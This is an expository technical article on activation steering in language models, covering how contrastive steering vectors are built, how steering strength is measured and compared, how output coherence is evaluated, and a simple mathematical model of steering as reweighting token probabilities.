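# How far a steering vector can be pushed before a language model's output degrades

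## Contrastive steering vectors and what their strength measures

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. It usually adds a fixed direction, called the steering vector, to the activations. To find this vector, researchers run the model on contrasting texts, some that show a behaviour and some that do not, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They have used such vectors to make models more or less sycophantic, honest, or likely to refuse a request.

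It is hard to decide how far to push a model. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), too small a push fails to produce the behaviour, and too large a push degrades the model's performance beyond repair. The user sets the size of the push with a single number, the steering coefficient, usually written α. However, two experiments that both use α = 2 may move their models by very different distances.

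### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Inside the model, every token has an activation (also called a hidden state), a list of numbers written h. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much early steering work, the list has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token on its own. Each part adds its output to the activation, so the activation at any depth is a running sum of everything the layers below have contributed. This running sum is called the residual stream. A vector added at layer 13 therefore remains in the sum at the last layer unless the outputs of later layers cancel it.

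A normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward part processes it. The length of a vector is its norm, written ‖h‖. Each part's output therefore depends mostly on the activation's direction and little on its norm. The norm still matters because each part adds its output to the stream as it was before rescaling. An output of norm 10 is a tenth as long as a stream of norm 100, but only a fortieth as long as a stream of norm 400.

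### From paired examples to a vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract the second prompt's activations at a chosen layer from the first's. They multiply the difference by an injection coefficient and add the result to the activations of the first few tokens of the user's prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally produced an insult. With the Love minus Hate vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful".

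The subtraction contributes to the steering effect. When Turner and colleagues added the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for a meaningful second prompt, the continuation stayed as hostile as before. Presumably much of what the model computes for a one-word prompt is unrelated to affection, and subtracting the activations for a well-matched second prompt removes that part.

A single pair still leaves a lot of noise, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the one pair with hundreds. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024.) Their raw material is a set of questions with two possible answers, A and B. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers copy the question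 twice and end one copy with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, here corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. The other copy ends with the opposite letter. They run the model on both, record the activation at the answer letter in a given layer, and subtract. Then they average the differences over all the questions in the dataset D:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [ h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it) ]

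Because every question contributes one example to each side, this is the same as subtracting the mean activation of the negative examples, μ₋, from that of the positive examples, μ₊, which is why the method is called difference of means. The two copies of a question differ only in the last letter, so whatever the model computes about the question cancels. The difference between the letters A and B also cancels, as long as each letter marks the behaviour about equally often.

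To steer, they add the vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h ← h + αv

A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues prompted Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, for an opinion on eating only dessert at every meal. With their sycophancy vector applied at layer 13, the response described this as a great idea at α = 2 and as unhealthy at α = −2.

The procedure has changed little since then, but the examples have. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) describes both methods with one update rule, treating a single pair as a very small dataset. Taimeskhanov and colleagues drop the multiple-choice format. They have a model write 500 responses that display a trait and either 500 that display its opposite or 500 to an empty prompt, then average the activations over all the tokens of each response. *Activation Steering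 for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), by Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, takes the direction from a logistic regression classifier, but reports that it lies close to the difference of means at every layer checked.

### What the coefficient leaves out

The update moves an activation by a distance of |α| times ‖v‖, so the coefficient alone does not give the size of the change. The vector's length depends on how differently the model represents the two sets of examples and how consistent those differences are, because differences that point in various directions partly cancel when averaged. It also depends on where the researcher records the activations. A vector averaged over whole responses may not be as long as one taken at a single answer letter.

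Turner and colleagues found that different vectors needed very different coefficients to steer GPT-2-XL. A vector for a conspiracy theory needed +1 at layer 23, Anger minus Calm needed +10 at layer 20, and a vector for the intent to praise needed +15 at layer 6. A vector from the single word "weddings" steered the model well at +1. At +100, a vector built from a pair of full sentences about weddings produced text that was still about weddings but no longer made sense. These coefficients can't be used to compare how hard the vectors pushed, because the vectors differ in length and are added at different layers.

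Panickssery and colleagues found that the steering vectors for their seven behaviours had different norms, so they made them all equally long, but the vectors still had unequal effects. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, moving α from −1 to 0 to +1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83. The same three settings of the sycophancy vector gave 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, a much smaller change with no consistent direction. So α can at best measure the distance moved, not the change in behaviour.

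The distance a steering vector moves an activation means little until it is compared with the activation's norm. A push of 50 is large for an activation of norm 100 but small for one of norm 1,000, and activations differ this much within a single model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm in GPT-2-XL grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. In most of the other models they examined, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches, although it fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

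This growth makes it harder to find the best layer for steering. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer with the same multiplier and did not adjust for differences in vector length between layers. They acknowledge that different layers may need different multipliers. If so, their ranking of layers partly reflects how well that one multiplier suited each layer. Activations also get longer at deeper layers, and steering vectors may not grow as fast. Turner and colleagues found that the ratio of their Anger minus Calm vector's norm to the norm of the activation it would modify shrank at deeper layers.

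Norms also vary between tokens in the same layer, by an amount that depends on the model family. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured this variation in seven models, three-quarters of the way through the layers, on ten text collections ranging from news to computer code. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the norm divided by its mean) for five of the models, rounded to the nearest per cent.

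| Model | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13% | 140% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 16% | 150% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 90% | 126% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11% | 479% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21% | 100% | 53% |

The very large figures in the middle column come largely from the start of the prompt. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token can have a far larger norm than the others, so a steering vector that rotates an ordinary token's activation a long way may barely rotate the first token's. In Gemma, Google's family of open models, the variation at the last prompt token ranges from 17 per cent on biomedical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to where the architecture places its normalisation steps. They also had to search a much wider range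 of α for Gemma than for the other models to reach the same degree of steering.

Differences in norm between tokens are a modest problem, about 10 to 15 per cent, for someone who steers only the generated tokens of an instruction-tuned Llama or Qwen model. They are a serious problem for anyone who also steers the prompt, works with a base model, or reuses a coefficient from one model family in another.

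The number of tokens that receive the vector also matters, and it varies widely between studies. Activation Addition changes a few positions at the front of the prompt. Contrastive Activation Addition changes every position after the prompt, so it applies the same push hundreds of times in a long answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every position of the input, while Herbster and colleagues test steering all tokens and steering only the response. The main experiment in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adds an unnormalised mean-difference vector at only one position, just before the model answers.

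These choices probably explain some of the differences in the coefficients that people report. At a coefficient of +10, the Anger minus Calm vector is nearly ten times as long as the activations it modifies. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of the stream at those positions then comes from the vector rather than the prompt. They were surprised that the model still wrote sensible text, which it did probably partly because most positions kept their own activations. Turner and colleagues also found that adding the vector at later positions steered more strongly, and that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax. Panickssery and colleagues, who steer every token after the prompt, suspect that doing so limits how hard they can push each one. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that ordinary prompting, by contrast, moves some tokens strongly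 and others barely at all.

The same α is also a far stronger intervention when applied at every layer than at one. Contrastive Activation Addition intervenes at one layer. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) presents a method that adds vectors to every attention head in every layer, with one α controlling the intensity of them all. Because the residual stream is a running sum, these additions accumulate. Adding the same αv to the stream at each of 32 layers contributes 32αv to the final sum, not counting the network's response to the additions. In practice each layer usually has its own vector, and the total is smaller because the vectors do not align perfectly. But Panickssery and colleagues showed that vectors from neighbouring layers are similar, so much of the accumulation remains.

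### Units of strength

Researchers report steering strength in several units, which are simple to convert once the norms are known. For example, if a steering vector has norm ‖v‖ = 20 and an activation has norm ‖h‖ = 100, a push of length 50 is 2.5 times the vector's norm and half the activation's norm.

If the vector is left unnormalised after the subtraction, the push corresponds to α = 2.5. This raw coefficient is the oldest convention and still a common one, but it is the hardest to compare across papers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take α as high as 200 on unnormalised vectors, partly to see what happens at the extreme. The dessert example above used α = 2, but this does not mean that their push was 100 times as strong.

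Dividing v by its norm gives a unit vector, s, in the same direction. The same push is now written as 50s, and α is a distance in activation space. Aparin and Gaintseva write additive steering as h + αs for this reason. Normalizing v removes its length from the comparison but not the norm of h, so a coefficient tuned on one model or layer may still be far too large or too small on another.

The push can also be expressed as a fraction of the activation's norm, here 50/100 = 0.5. Turner and colleagues computed this ratio to see how large their modifications were. It allows comparisons between shallow and deep layers, or between Llama and Gemma, but requires measuring ‖h‖ and choosing between each token's own norm and an average. With an average, tokens whose norms are far from it still receive a disproportionately large or small push.

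The remaining unit is the gap between the two classes of examples. Herbster and colleagues project each example's activation onto the steering direction, which gives the signed length of its component along that direction. They then scale the vector so that its length equals the distance between the average projections of the positive and negative examples. Adding the vector with α = 1 therefore moves a typical negative activation to the position of a typical positive one along this direction. For a plain difference of means, ‖v‖ already equals this gap, so the raw coefficient and the number of gaps are the same, 2.5 in the example. The two differ once someone rescales the vector, as Panickssery and colleagues did to equalise their seven behaviours.

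Of the four, the class gap has the clearest connection to the data. At α = 5, the average example has moved well past anything typical of the positive class. However, Herbster and colleagues compute the gap from activations averaged over whole responses, while steering acts on single tokens, whose activations may differ from that average. The symbol α alone also doesn't identify the unit, because the same paper uses it differently in two other methods. In one, it is the number of standard deviations beyond the positive mean, and in the other, it is how far to reflect an activation across a boundary.

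None of these units accounts for how much of the behaviour is present before steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection to Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds the same vector whether or not the model was already about to refuse. The coefficient alone therefore does not determine what the steered model does.

### One activation, worked through

The cosine similarity between an activation and the unit vector s is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the activation's length.

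An activation of norm 100 whose cosine similarity with s is 0.10 has a projection of 10 on s and a perpendicular component of length √(100² − 10²), or about 99.5. Adding 50s raises the projection to 60 and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. The new norm is √(60² + 99.5²), about 116, and the new cosine is 60/116, about 0.52. The angle between the activation and s falls from 84 degrees to 59. Adding 200s to the original activation instead raises the projection to 210, the norm to 232 and the cosine to 0.90.

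Now take a token whose activation has the same cosine of 0.10 but a norm of 400. Its projection is 40, and adding 50s raises it to only 90. The norm becomes 408 and the cosine 0.22. The same coefficient and vector turn this activation by 7 degrees, compared with 25 degrees for the previous one.

| Starting norm | Starting cosine | Added | New norm | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 50s | 116 | 0.52 |
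| 100 | 0.10 | 200s | 232 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 50s | 408 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 200s | 465 | 0.52 |
| 100 | −0.50 | 50s | 87 | 0.00 |

The fourth row shows what it takes to turn the longer activation as far as the shorter one: four times the coefficient, for four times the norm. In general, if c is the starting cosine and t = α/‖h‖, then

new cosine = (c + t) / √(1 + 2ct + t²)

new norm = ‖h‖ √(1 + 2ct + t²)

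How far an activation turns depends only on the starting cosine c and the ratio of the push to the activation's norm. The dependence on this ratio is the best argument for quoting strength as a fraction of the norm. The last row of the table shows the effect of c. If an activation starts out pointing partly away from s, steering shortens it at first, because the push cancels the part that points away from s. A large enough α will still make it longer than it was.

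The turn also becomes more expensive as it proceeds. Aparin and Gaintseva give a formula for the α that brings a token to a chosen cosine γ:

α = ‖h‖ ( γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

For the activation of norm 100 and cosine 0.10, raising the cosine to 0.5 takes α ≈ 47, to 0.9 about 195, and to 0.99 about 688. As the cosine approaches 1, increasing α almost entirely lengthens the activation and changes its direction very little.

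Aparin and Gaintseva observed this unevenness between tokens in real models. They tuned a single coefficient so that the average cosine across tokens matched a target, but the cosines of individual tokens were widely scattered around that target. When they instead computed α separately for each token with the formula above, the scatter almost vanished. So one coefficient steers different tokens by different amounts, even after careful tuning. It also changes the angle and the norm of each activation together, so finding out which change makes output break down at a high α takes experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed.

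## What coherence means and how it is measured

Researchers often use "incoherence" to describe several different failures in steered text. A strong push may produce broken grammar or strings that are not words, or make the model repeat itself. The text may also read well but ignore the prompt. Steering can even make the model lose knowledge or skills, and this loss may not show in the prose.

Fluency is grammar and natural phrasing, judged sentence by sentence. Coherence also requires the text to be consistent and intelligible as a whole. Relevance is whether the text answers the prompt. Capability is what the model can do, such as recall facts, solve problems or keep to a required format.

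A text can fail on one measure of coherence and pass on another. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of making Llama-3-8B-Instruct sound sad, and had a second language model score fluency and relevance separately from 0 to 2. In one test, they asked the model how it defined art. With a difference-of-means vector at strength 0.4, the answer stayed on the subject and scored 1 for fluency and 2 for relevance. At 0.6, it repeated phrases like "a sense of loss that is a sense of grief" and scored 0 on both. They also tested SpotLight, a method that raises the model's attention to the instruction instead of adding a vector. When they turned it up, the answer was readable enough to score 1 for fluency, but it was all about feeling sad and scored 0 for relevance.

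### Perplexity

A common automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, the cross-entropy H is the average surprise per token, and perplexity is its exponential:

H = −(1/T) Σ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^H

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Garbled text usually has a much higher perplexity, because a model trained on ordinary writing gives low probabilities to tokens that make the text ungrammatical or nonsensical.

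Steering studies apply this formula in two ways. Usually the steered model writes a text and the unsteered model scores it, which measures how improbable the output is under the original model. Other studies have the steered model score ordinary human text, which measures how much steering has disturbed its predictions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses the second method on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while subtracting deception vectors at layers 19 to 32. With a fabrication vector taken from the last token of the prompt, perplexity was 5.2 at a magnitude of 0.5 and 13.9 at 1.5. With the corresponding vector taken from response tokens, it rose from 8.0 to 276 between the same magnitudes. Random vectors left perplexity near the baseline.

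Measuring a steered model's perplexity on human text prevents it from lowering its score by writing something easy to predict. But the model's input at every step is human text, so its own mistakes never become part of that input. A model may do tolerably on this test and still start producing nonsense after a few hundred tokens of its own writing.

A more serious flaw in scoring the model's own output is that loops are easy to predict. Suppose an answer opens with ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.05, then repeats one phrase for ninety tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. H is about 0.35 and perplexity about 1.4, far better than good prose would get. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity in looping text and concludes that perplexity alone is not enough to detect degeneration.

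In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) added emotion vectors at every layer, with their strength set as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. Jeong compared perplexity at fractions of 0.005 and 0.05 and sorted the models into three regimes: "surgical", where steering transforms the text but leaves it coherent; repetitive collapse; and "explosive" breakdown.

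| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Surgical |
| Gemma-2 2B (base) | 29.8 | 5.0 | Surgical |
| Gemma-3 1B (instruction-tuned) | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Llama-3.2 3B (base) | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Explosive |

Gemma-3's perplexity improved threefold, falling while its output was collapsing into repetition. Perplexity fell even more for the base version of Gemma-2, yet Jeong counts its output as coherent. A fall in perplexity therefore shows that the output has changed, but someone has to read the text to find out how.

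Some researchers therefore set a lower limit on perplexity as well as an upper one. *CircuitSteer* (2026) accepts only normalised perplexities between 0.01 and 1.5, and treats values near zero as a sign of repetition. The idea is sound, but a lower limit of 0.01 is very loose. If 1 is the unsteered model's perplexity, as the results suggest, a drop to a third of that, like the one in Gemma-3, would be well within the limits.

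Perplexity under the unsteered model also rises when steering works, since steering is meant to produce text that the unsteered model would be unlikely to write. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that likelihood under the unsteered model was negatively correlated with genuine changes of style. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many features, each with a direction that researchers can steer along. Choosing a coefficient by this likelihood would therefore favour steering that does little. Herbster and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the scoring model a system prompt that asks for the desired behaviour, which makes an honest answer, for example, more likely under that model. However, they score only the first 50 tokens, to keep answers of different lengths comparable, so they miss any later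 breakdown.

A few very bad outputs can dominate an average perplexity. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate model, GPT-2-medium, to score the steered text, and attributes average perplexity increases above 100 percentage points to collapsed generations. Mild damage to every output could produce the same average but would need a different remedy.

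### Repetition and diversity

A simple measure of repetition is the share of a text's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens or words, that have already appeared in it. If a four-token phrase repeats to fill 100 tokens, the text contains 97 four-grams but only four distinct ones, so 96 per cent are repeats. In ordinary prose the figure is close to zero. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of steering verb tense and aspect, sets limits of 0.25 for repeated single items, 0.3 for pairs and 0.2 for runs of four. The single-item limit has to be interpreted in light of the text's length, because even a good long text reuses words like "the".

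*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) instead measures coverage, the largest share of a text that any one recurring n-gram accounts for. In its tests on pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed, loops appeared in 26.6 per cent of outputs when the model always chose its most likely token (greedy decoding), but in only 5.9 per cent when it sampled. Replacing the first two tokens of a loop with other likely ones cut these rates to 10.8 and 0.7 per cent. The decoding rule alone can therefore change the amount of repetition several times over. Jeong decodes greedily, while Herbster and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6, and that difference alone means their repetition results are not comparable.

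Counting exact n-grams misses a model that repeats a point in new words. For multi-turn conversations, Herbster and colleagues convert each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. They count a sentence as reused if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of a sentence from an earlier turn exceeds 0.8.

Text can also degrade without looping. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked their steered outputs with the usual detectors for loops and abnormal length. In some settings, these detectors flagged no outputs, even though word variety had fallen to a third of the baseline. One intervention turned recipes and tyre-changing instructions into sentence frames filled with placeholders. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen now combine a loop detector, a measure of word variety, the text's likelihood under the unsteered model, and a check on how far steering has moved the activations.

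Answer length is another signal, and it is easy to measure. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion by adding a fixed vector, answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once α reached 4. They capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so many of these were probably cut off.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes degenerate outputs, made of repeated words, stray punctuation or empty formatting, that automated safety classifiers may count as successful steering. A reported success rate can therefore include meaningless text unless the researchers remove it before counting.

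### Judge scores

These statistics don't measure whether an answer makes sense. To assess that, most recent studies use a second language model to score the answer given the question, often from 0 to 100. This judge model can detect rambling, contradiction and evasion, but its score depends on its instructions, which vary.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, use a coherence prompt with a scale from 0, for text that is not valid English, to 100, for an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question and contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. Text that makes some sense but rambles gets 50. Herbster and colleagues use one score to cover fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance, and put off-topic answers in the same lowest band as nonsense. Guardieiro and colleagues score fluency and relevance separately, and an answer can be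 relevant even if it is wrong. A well-written, on-topic answer full of invented facts might get a low score from Izawa and colleagues' prompt but high scores under the other two schemes.

A judge may also lower the coherence score because of the trait being steered. Izawa and colleagues instruct the judge to treat coherence as independent of other traits, and they allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100. But they also reserve the top score for answers without hallucinations, and hallucination is one of their six traits. Amplifying that trait should therefore lower the coherence score even if the prose stays perfect. Humour may lower it too. One unsteered answer about recycling, written under a system prompt with an instruction to make jokes, scored 78.3. The answer is grammatical and addresses the question, so the jokes are the likeliest reason it lost points.

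Izawa and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against three people. Each person saw 60 pairs of answers and picked the more coherent one in each pair. On average, they agreed with the judge 91.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was 100 per cent for sycophancy and humour but only 80 per cent for "evil" and "loser". The comparisons were easy because the judge had scored one answer in every pair above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The check therefore shows that the judge can tell sound text from badly broken text, but not that human readers would notice a difference between 75 and 85. Researchers often choose a coefficient based on differences of that size.

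### Benchmarks of capability

Researchers usually test capability by running standard benchmarks on the steered model. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words. In MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a judge rates open-ended answers.

The score on a multiple-choice test usually depends on a single token, the letter of the answer. If steering starts only with the response, the model processes the whole question without steering, and the vector then acts on one position or very few. In a long answer, the vector acts on hundreds of positions, and each new token depends on the steered tokens before it.

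*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) studies long fiction that a model writes by repeatedly continuing its own output, with steering to make it follow a planned course on the Beaufort scale of wind force. In one set of runs, a judge flagged 65 per cent of passages as degenerate under constant steering, 50 per cent without steering and 44 per cent with prompting alone. Much of the drift would have happened without steering because the text was long, but incoherent language rose most under constant steering.

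### How the measures compare in one experiment

Izawa and colleagues ran most of these measures side by side on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built difference-of-means vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character who expects to fail. Each vector is the mean activation over all response tokens under system prompts that ask for the trait, minus the same mean under neutral prompts. They added the vector at every response token, at layer 20 in Qwen (16 for hallucination) and layer 16 in Llama. For each trait, they combined 20 new questions with ten system prompts, five asking for the trait and five neutral, for 200 samples. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and averaged the results over five runs.

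Amplifying a trait made coherence collapse but barely changed MMLU scores. No persona vector except hallucination lowered the score by more than 0.5 per cent, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. IFEval scores fell modestly, and only at larger coefficients than those at which coherence collapsed, probably because IFEval's checks are mechanical. For example, a rambling answer can still meet a minimum word count.

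Perplexity, which they computed by feeding each answer back into the unsteered model, was unreliable in a different way. In Llama, it rose steeply when they amplified a trait and roughly followed the loss of coherence. In Qwen, it rose about as much when they suppressed a trait as when they amplified it, although coherence did not fall equally in both directions.

Steering does not always leave knowledge unharmed. Herbster and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector lowered scores on MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, even at the coefficients they had selected as best. They pushed by two to four times the gap between the classes, and in their main experiments they steered the prompt as well as the response. Either difference could explain why their MMLU scores fell and those of Izawa and colleagues did not.

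Sample answers from Qwen show how quickly the text breaks down. The table gives the judge's scores for individual answers, all written under a system prompt that already asked for the trait. The humorous answers are about recycling, and the "loser" answers are about what to tell the team after missing a deadline.

| α | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
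| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At α = 1 the humorous answer still roughly gives recycling advice, buried in film references. At 2.5 it is mostly the word "like", and even its humour score has dropped. The "loser" answer at 2.5 still consists of sentences, though they wander badly, and its trait score is at its highest. A third persona degraded more slowly at first. Its passionate social media post about saving a bookshop scored 94.4 for coherence without steering and 91.9 at α = 1, but only 18.8 at 2.5. These are individual answers, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between traits.

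Because these vectors are unnormalised, each unit of α shifts the activations by a full class gap, so even small coefficients make large changes. Under a system prompt that asks for humour, the activations are already near the humorous side of that gap, and adding the vector once moves them about another full gap past it. In later experiments, Izawa and colleagues use α up to 10 in the residual stream and up to 14 when they steer only a few attention heads.

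Coherence fell at smaller coefficients and more steeply when they added a vector to amplify a trait than when they subtracted it to suppress the trait. With subtraction, coherence began to fall only when the coefficient was excessive. They saw this difference in all six personas and both models, and attribute it to amplification pushing the model towards text that it would hardly ever write.

The judge may account for part of this asymmetry. If it deducts points for jokes, malice or invented facts, amplifying those traits will lower the score more than suppressing them, regardless of the quality of the prose. The annotators also noticed that low-scoring answers in the passionate, humorous and sycophantic sets often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, which are arguably matters of style. But the judge's scoring habits can't explain an answer that repeats "like" dozens of times,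 so the collapse at the upper end of the range is real. The size of the asymmetry is uncertain in the middle of the range, from about 90 down to 70.

### What a sound evaluation would report

An evaluation needs the same scores for the unsteered model, on the same prompts and with the same decoding settings. It also needs them for a model prompted to show the trait. If the judge gives prompted humour 78 and prompted enthusiasm 94, a steered humorous answer at 75 has lost very little coherence. Without the prompted scores, an evaluation can't distinguish damage caused by steering from the judge's tendency to score the trait lower.

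Studies should score fluency and relevance separately, and should also count repetition and measure word variety. Perplexity is still worth reporting if the study states which model scored which text and treats a sharp fall as a warning. For capability, a multiple-choice test takes little compute, but studies should pair it with a task that requires answers as long as those the steered model will give in use.

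Average scores are best reported with the share of outputs that failed. Guardieiro and colleagues tune each method to keep its average fluency at 1 or more out of 2, but a method could meet that condition with half its answers perfect and half of them gibberish. Studies also use different cut-offs. Izawa and colleagues compare methods only where coherence is at least 80, which their own unsteered answer about recycling would narrowly miss. Herbster and colleagues require 90 per cent of the coherence of an unsteered model with a benign system prompt. The width of the operating window, the range of strengths at which the behaviour appears and the text is still acceptable, depends on which of these rules a study adopts. It is therefore more useful to publish scores for every coefficient tested, in both directions, than only the best one. A few complete outputs from each strength also help, since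 many of the failures above are obvious on reading.

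## A mathematical account of increasing strength

Some published scores follow regular curves as the steering coefficient, α, changes. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, in base and instruction-tuned versions, towards and away from concepts such as humour and truthfulness. At each of 31 strengths, they used a classifier to check whether each reply showed the concept. The share of replies that did followed an S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rose almost in a straight line near α = 0 and flattened once nearly every reply showed the concept. They also measured the steered model's perplexity on 128 high-quality conversations. The logarithm of perplexity, the cross-entropy H, grew with the square of α, so doubling the strength roughly quadrupled the increase.

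They fitted both shapes to their data without deriving them. Two years later, in a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived similar curves from a simplified language model. They also found that as α grows, most individual tokens become more likely and then less likely.

### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model, called the unconstrained features model, has no attention or feed-forward layers. It covers a fixed set of training texts, or contexts, and gives each context c its own activation h, which training can set to any vector (hence "unconstrained"). A matrix W, the decoder, turns the activation into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to give probabilities.

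Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, meaning the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. This assumption is realistic for such a small problem. When they trained one of these models by gradient descent, it reached a loss of 1.3318, and the theoretical minimum is about 1.3317.

They also treat each concept as a set of tokens, with no token in two sets. Their example has nine letters in three alphabets (lowercase, uppercase and Greek). Every context uses a single alphabet, and each letter is more likely after a context in its own alphabet than after a context in another. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

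This assumption is unrealistic, as the paper concedes, because a concept such as honesty is not a list of words. The assumption determines which tokens gain from steering, but the central formula below needs only the linear decoder and perfect training.

### Steering as reweighting

The steering vector v is the usual difference of means, taken over a set P of positive contexts and an equally large set N of negative ones. The effect of v on a token z depends on one number, the token's log-odds:

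M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over P − average of log p(z | c) over N

A token with M = 2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely in the positive contexts as in the negative ones. A token with a negative M is more likely in the negative contexts.

Because the decoder is linear, steering changes the logits from Wh to Wh + αWv. The vector Wv is the average of the logits over the positive contexts minus their average over the negative ones. Under perfect training, the logit of token z in context c is log p(z | c) plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context. The entry of Wv for token z is therefore M(z) plus a constant. Softmax ignores constants shared by all tokens, which leaves

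p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p(z′ | c) e^{αM(z′)}

Steering multiplies each token's probability by e^{αM(z)} and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula no longer contains the activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also give an equivalent form that depends only on the differences in M between tokens.

Suppose that each of the nine letters has a probability of 0.3 after a context in its own alphabet and 1/60 after any other. If lowercase contexts are positive and uppercase contexts are negative, M is log 18, or about 2.89, for lowercase letters, −2.89 for uppercase letters and 0 for Greek ones. After an uppercase context, steering at α = 1 multiplies the lowercase probabilities by 18 and divides the uppercase ones by 18, which gives exactly the distribution that follows a lowercase context. Larger values of α exaggerate this shift from uppercase to lowercase. At α = 2, the lowercase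 letters have a combined probability of 0.997, above the 0.9 that is their highest after any context in the training data.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

In the alphabet example, all the lowercase letters have the same log-odds. Usually the log-odds of the target concept's tokens differ, so steering also changes those tokens' probabilities relative to each other. For example, suppose three tokens start with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and have log-odds 2, 1 and −1, and the first two belong to the target concept. At α = 1 their weights are 0.1 × e² = 0.739, 0.2 × e = 0.544 and 0.7 × e⁻¹ = 0.258. Dividing by the sum, 1.540, gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17.

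| α | Token 1 (M = 2) | Token 2 (M = 1) | Token 3 (M = −1) | Target concept in total | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.91 |

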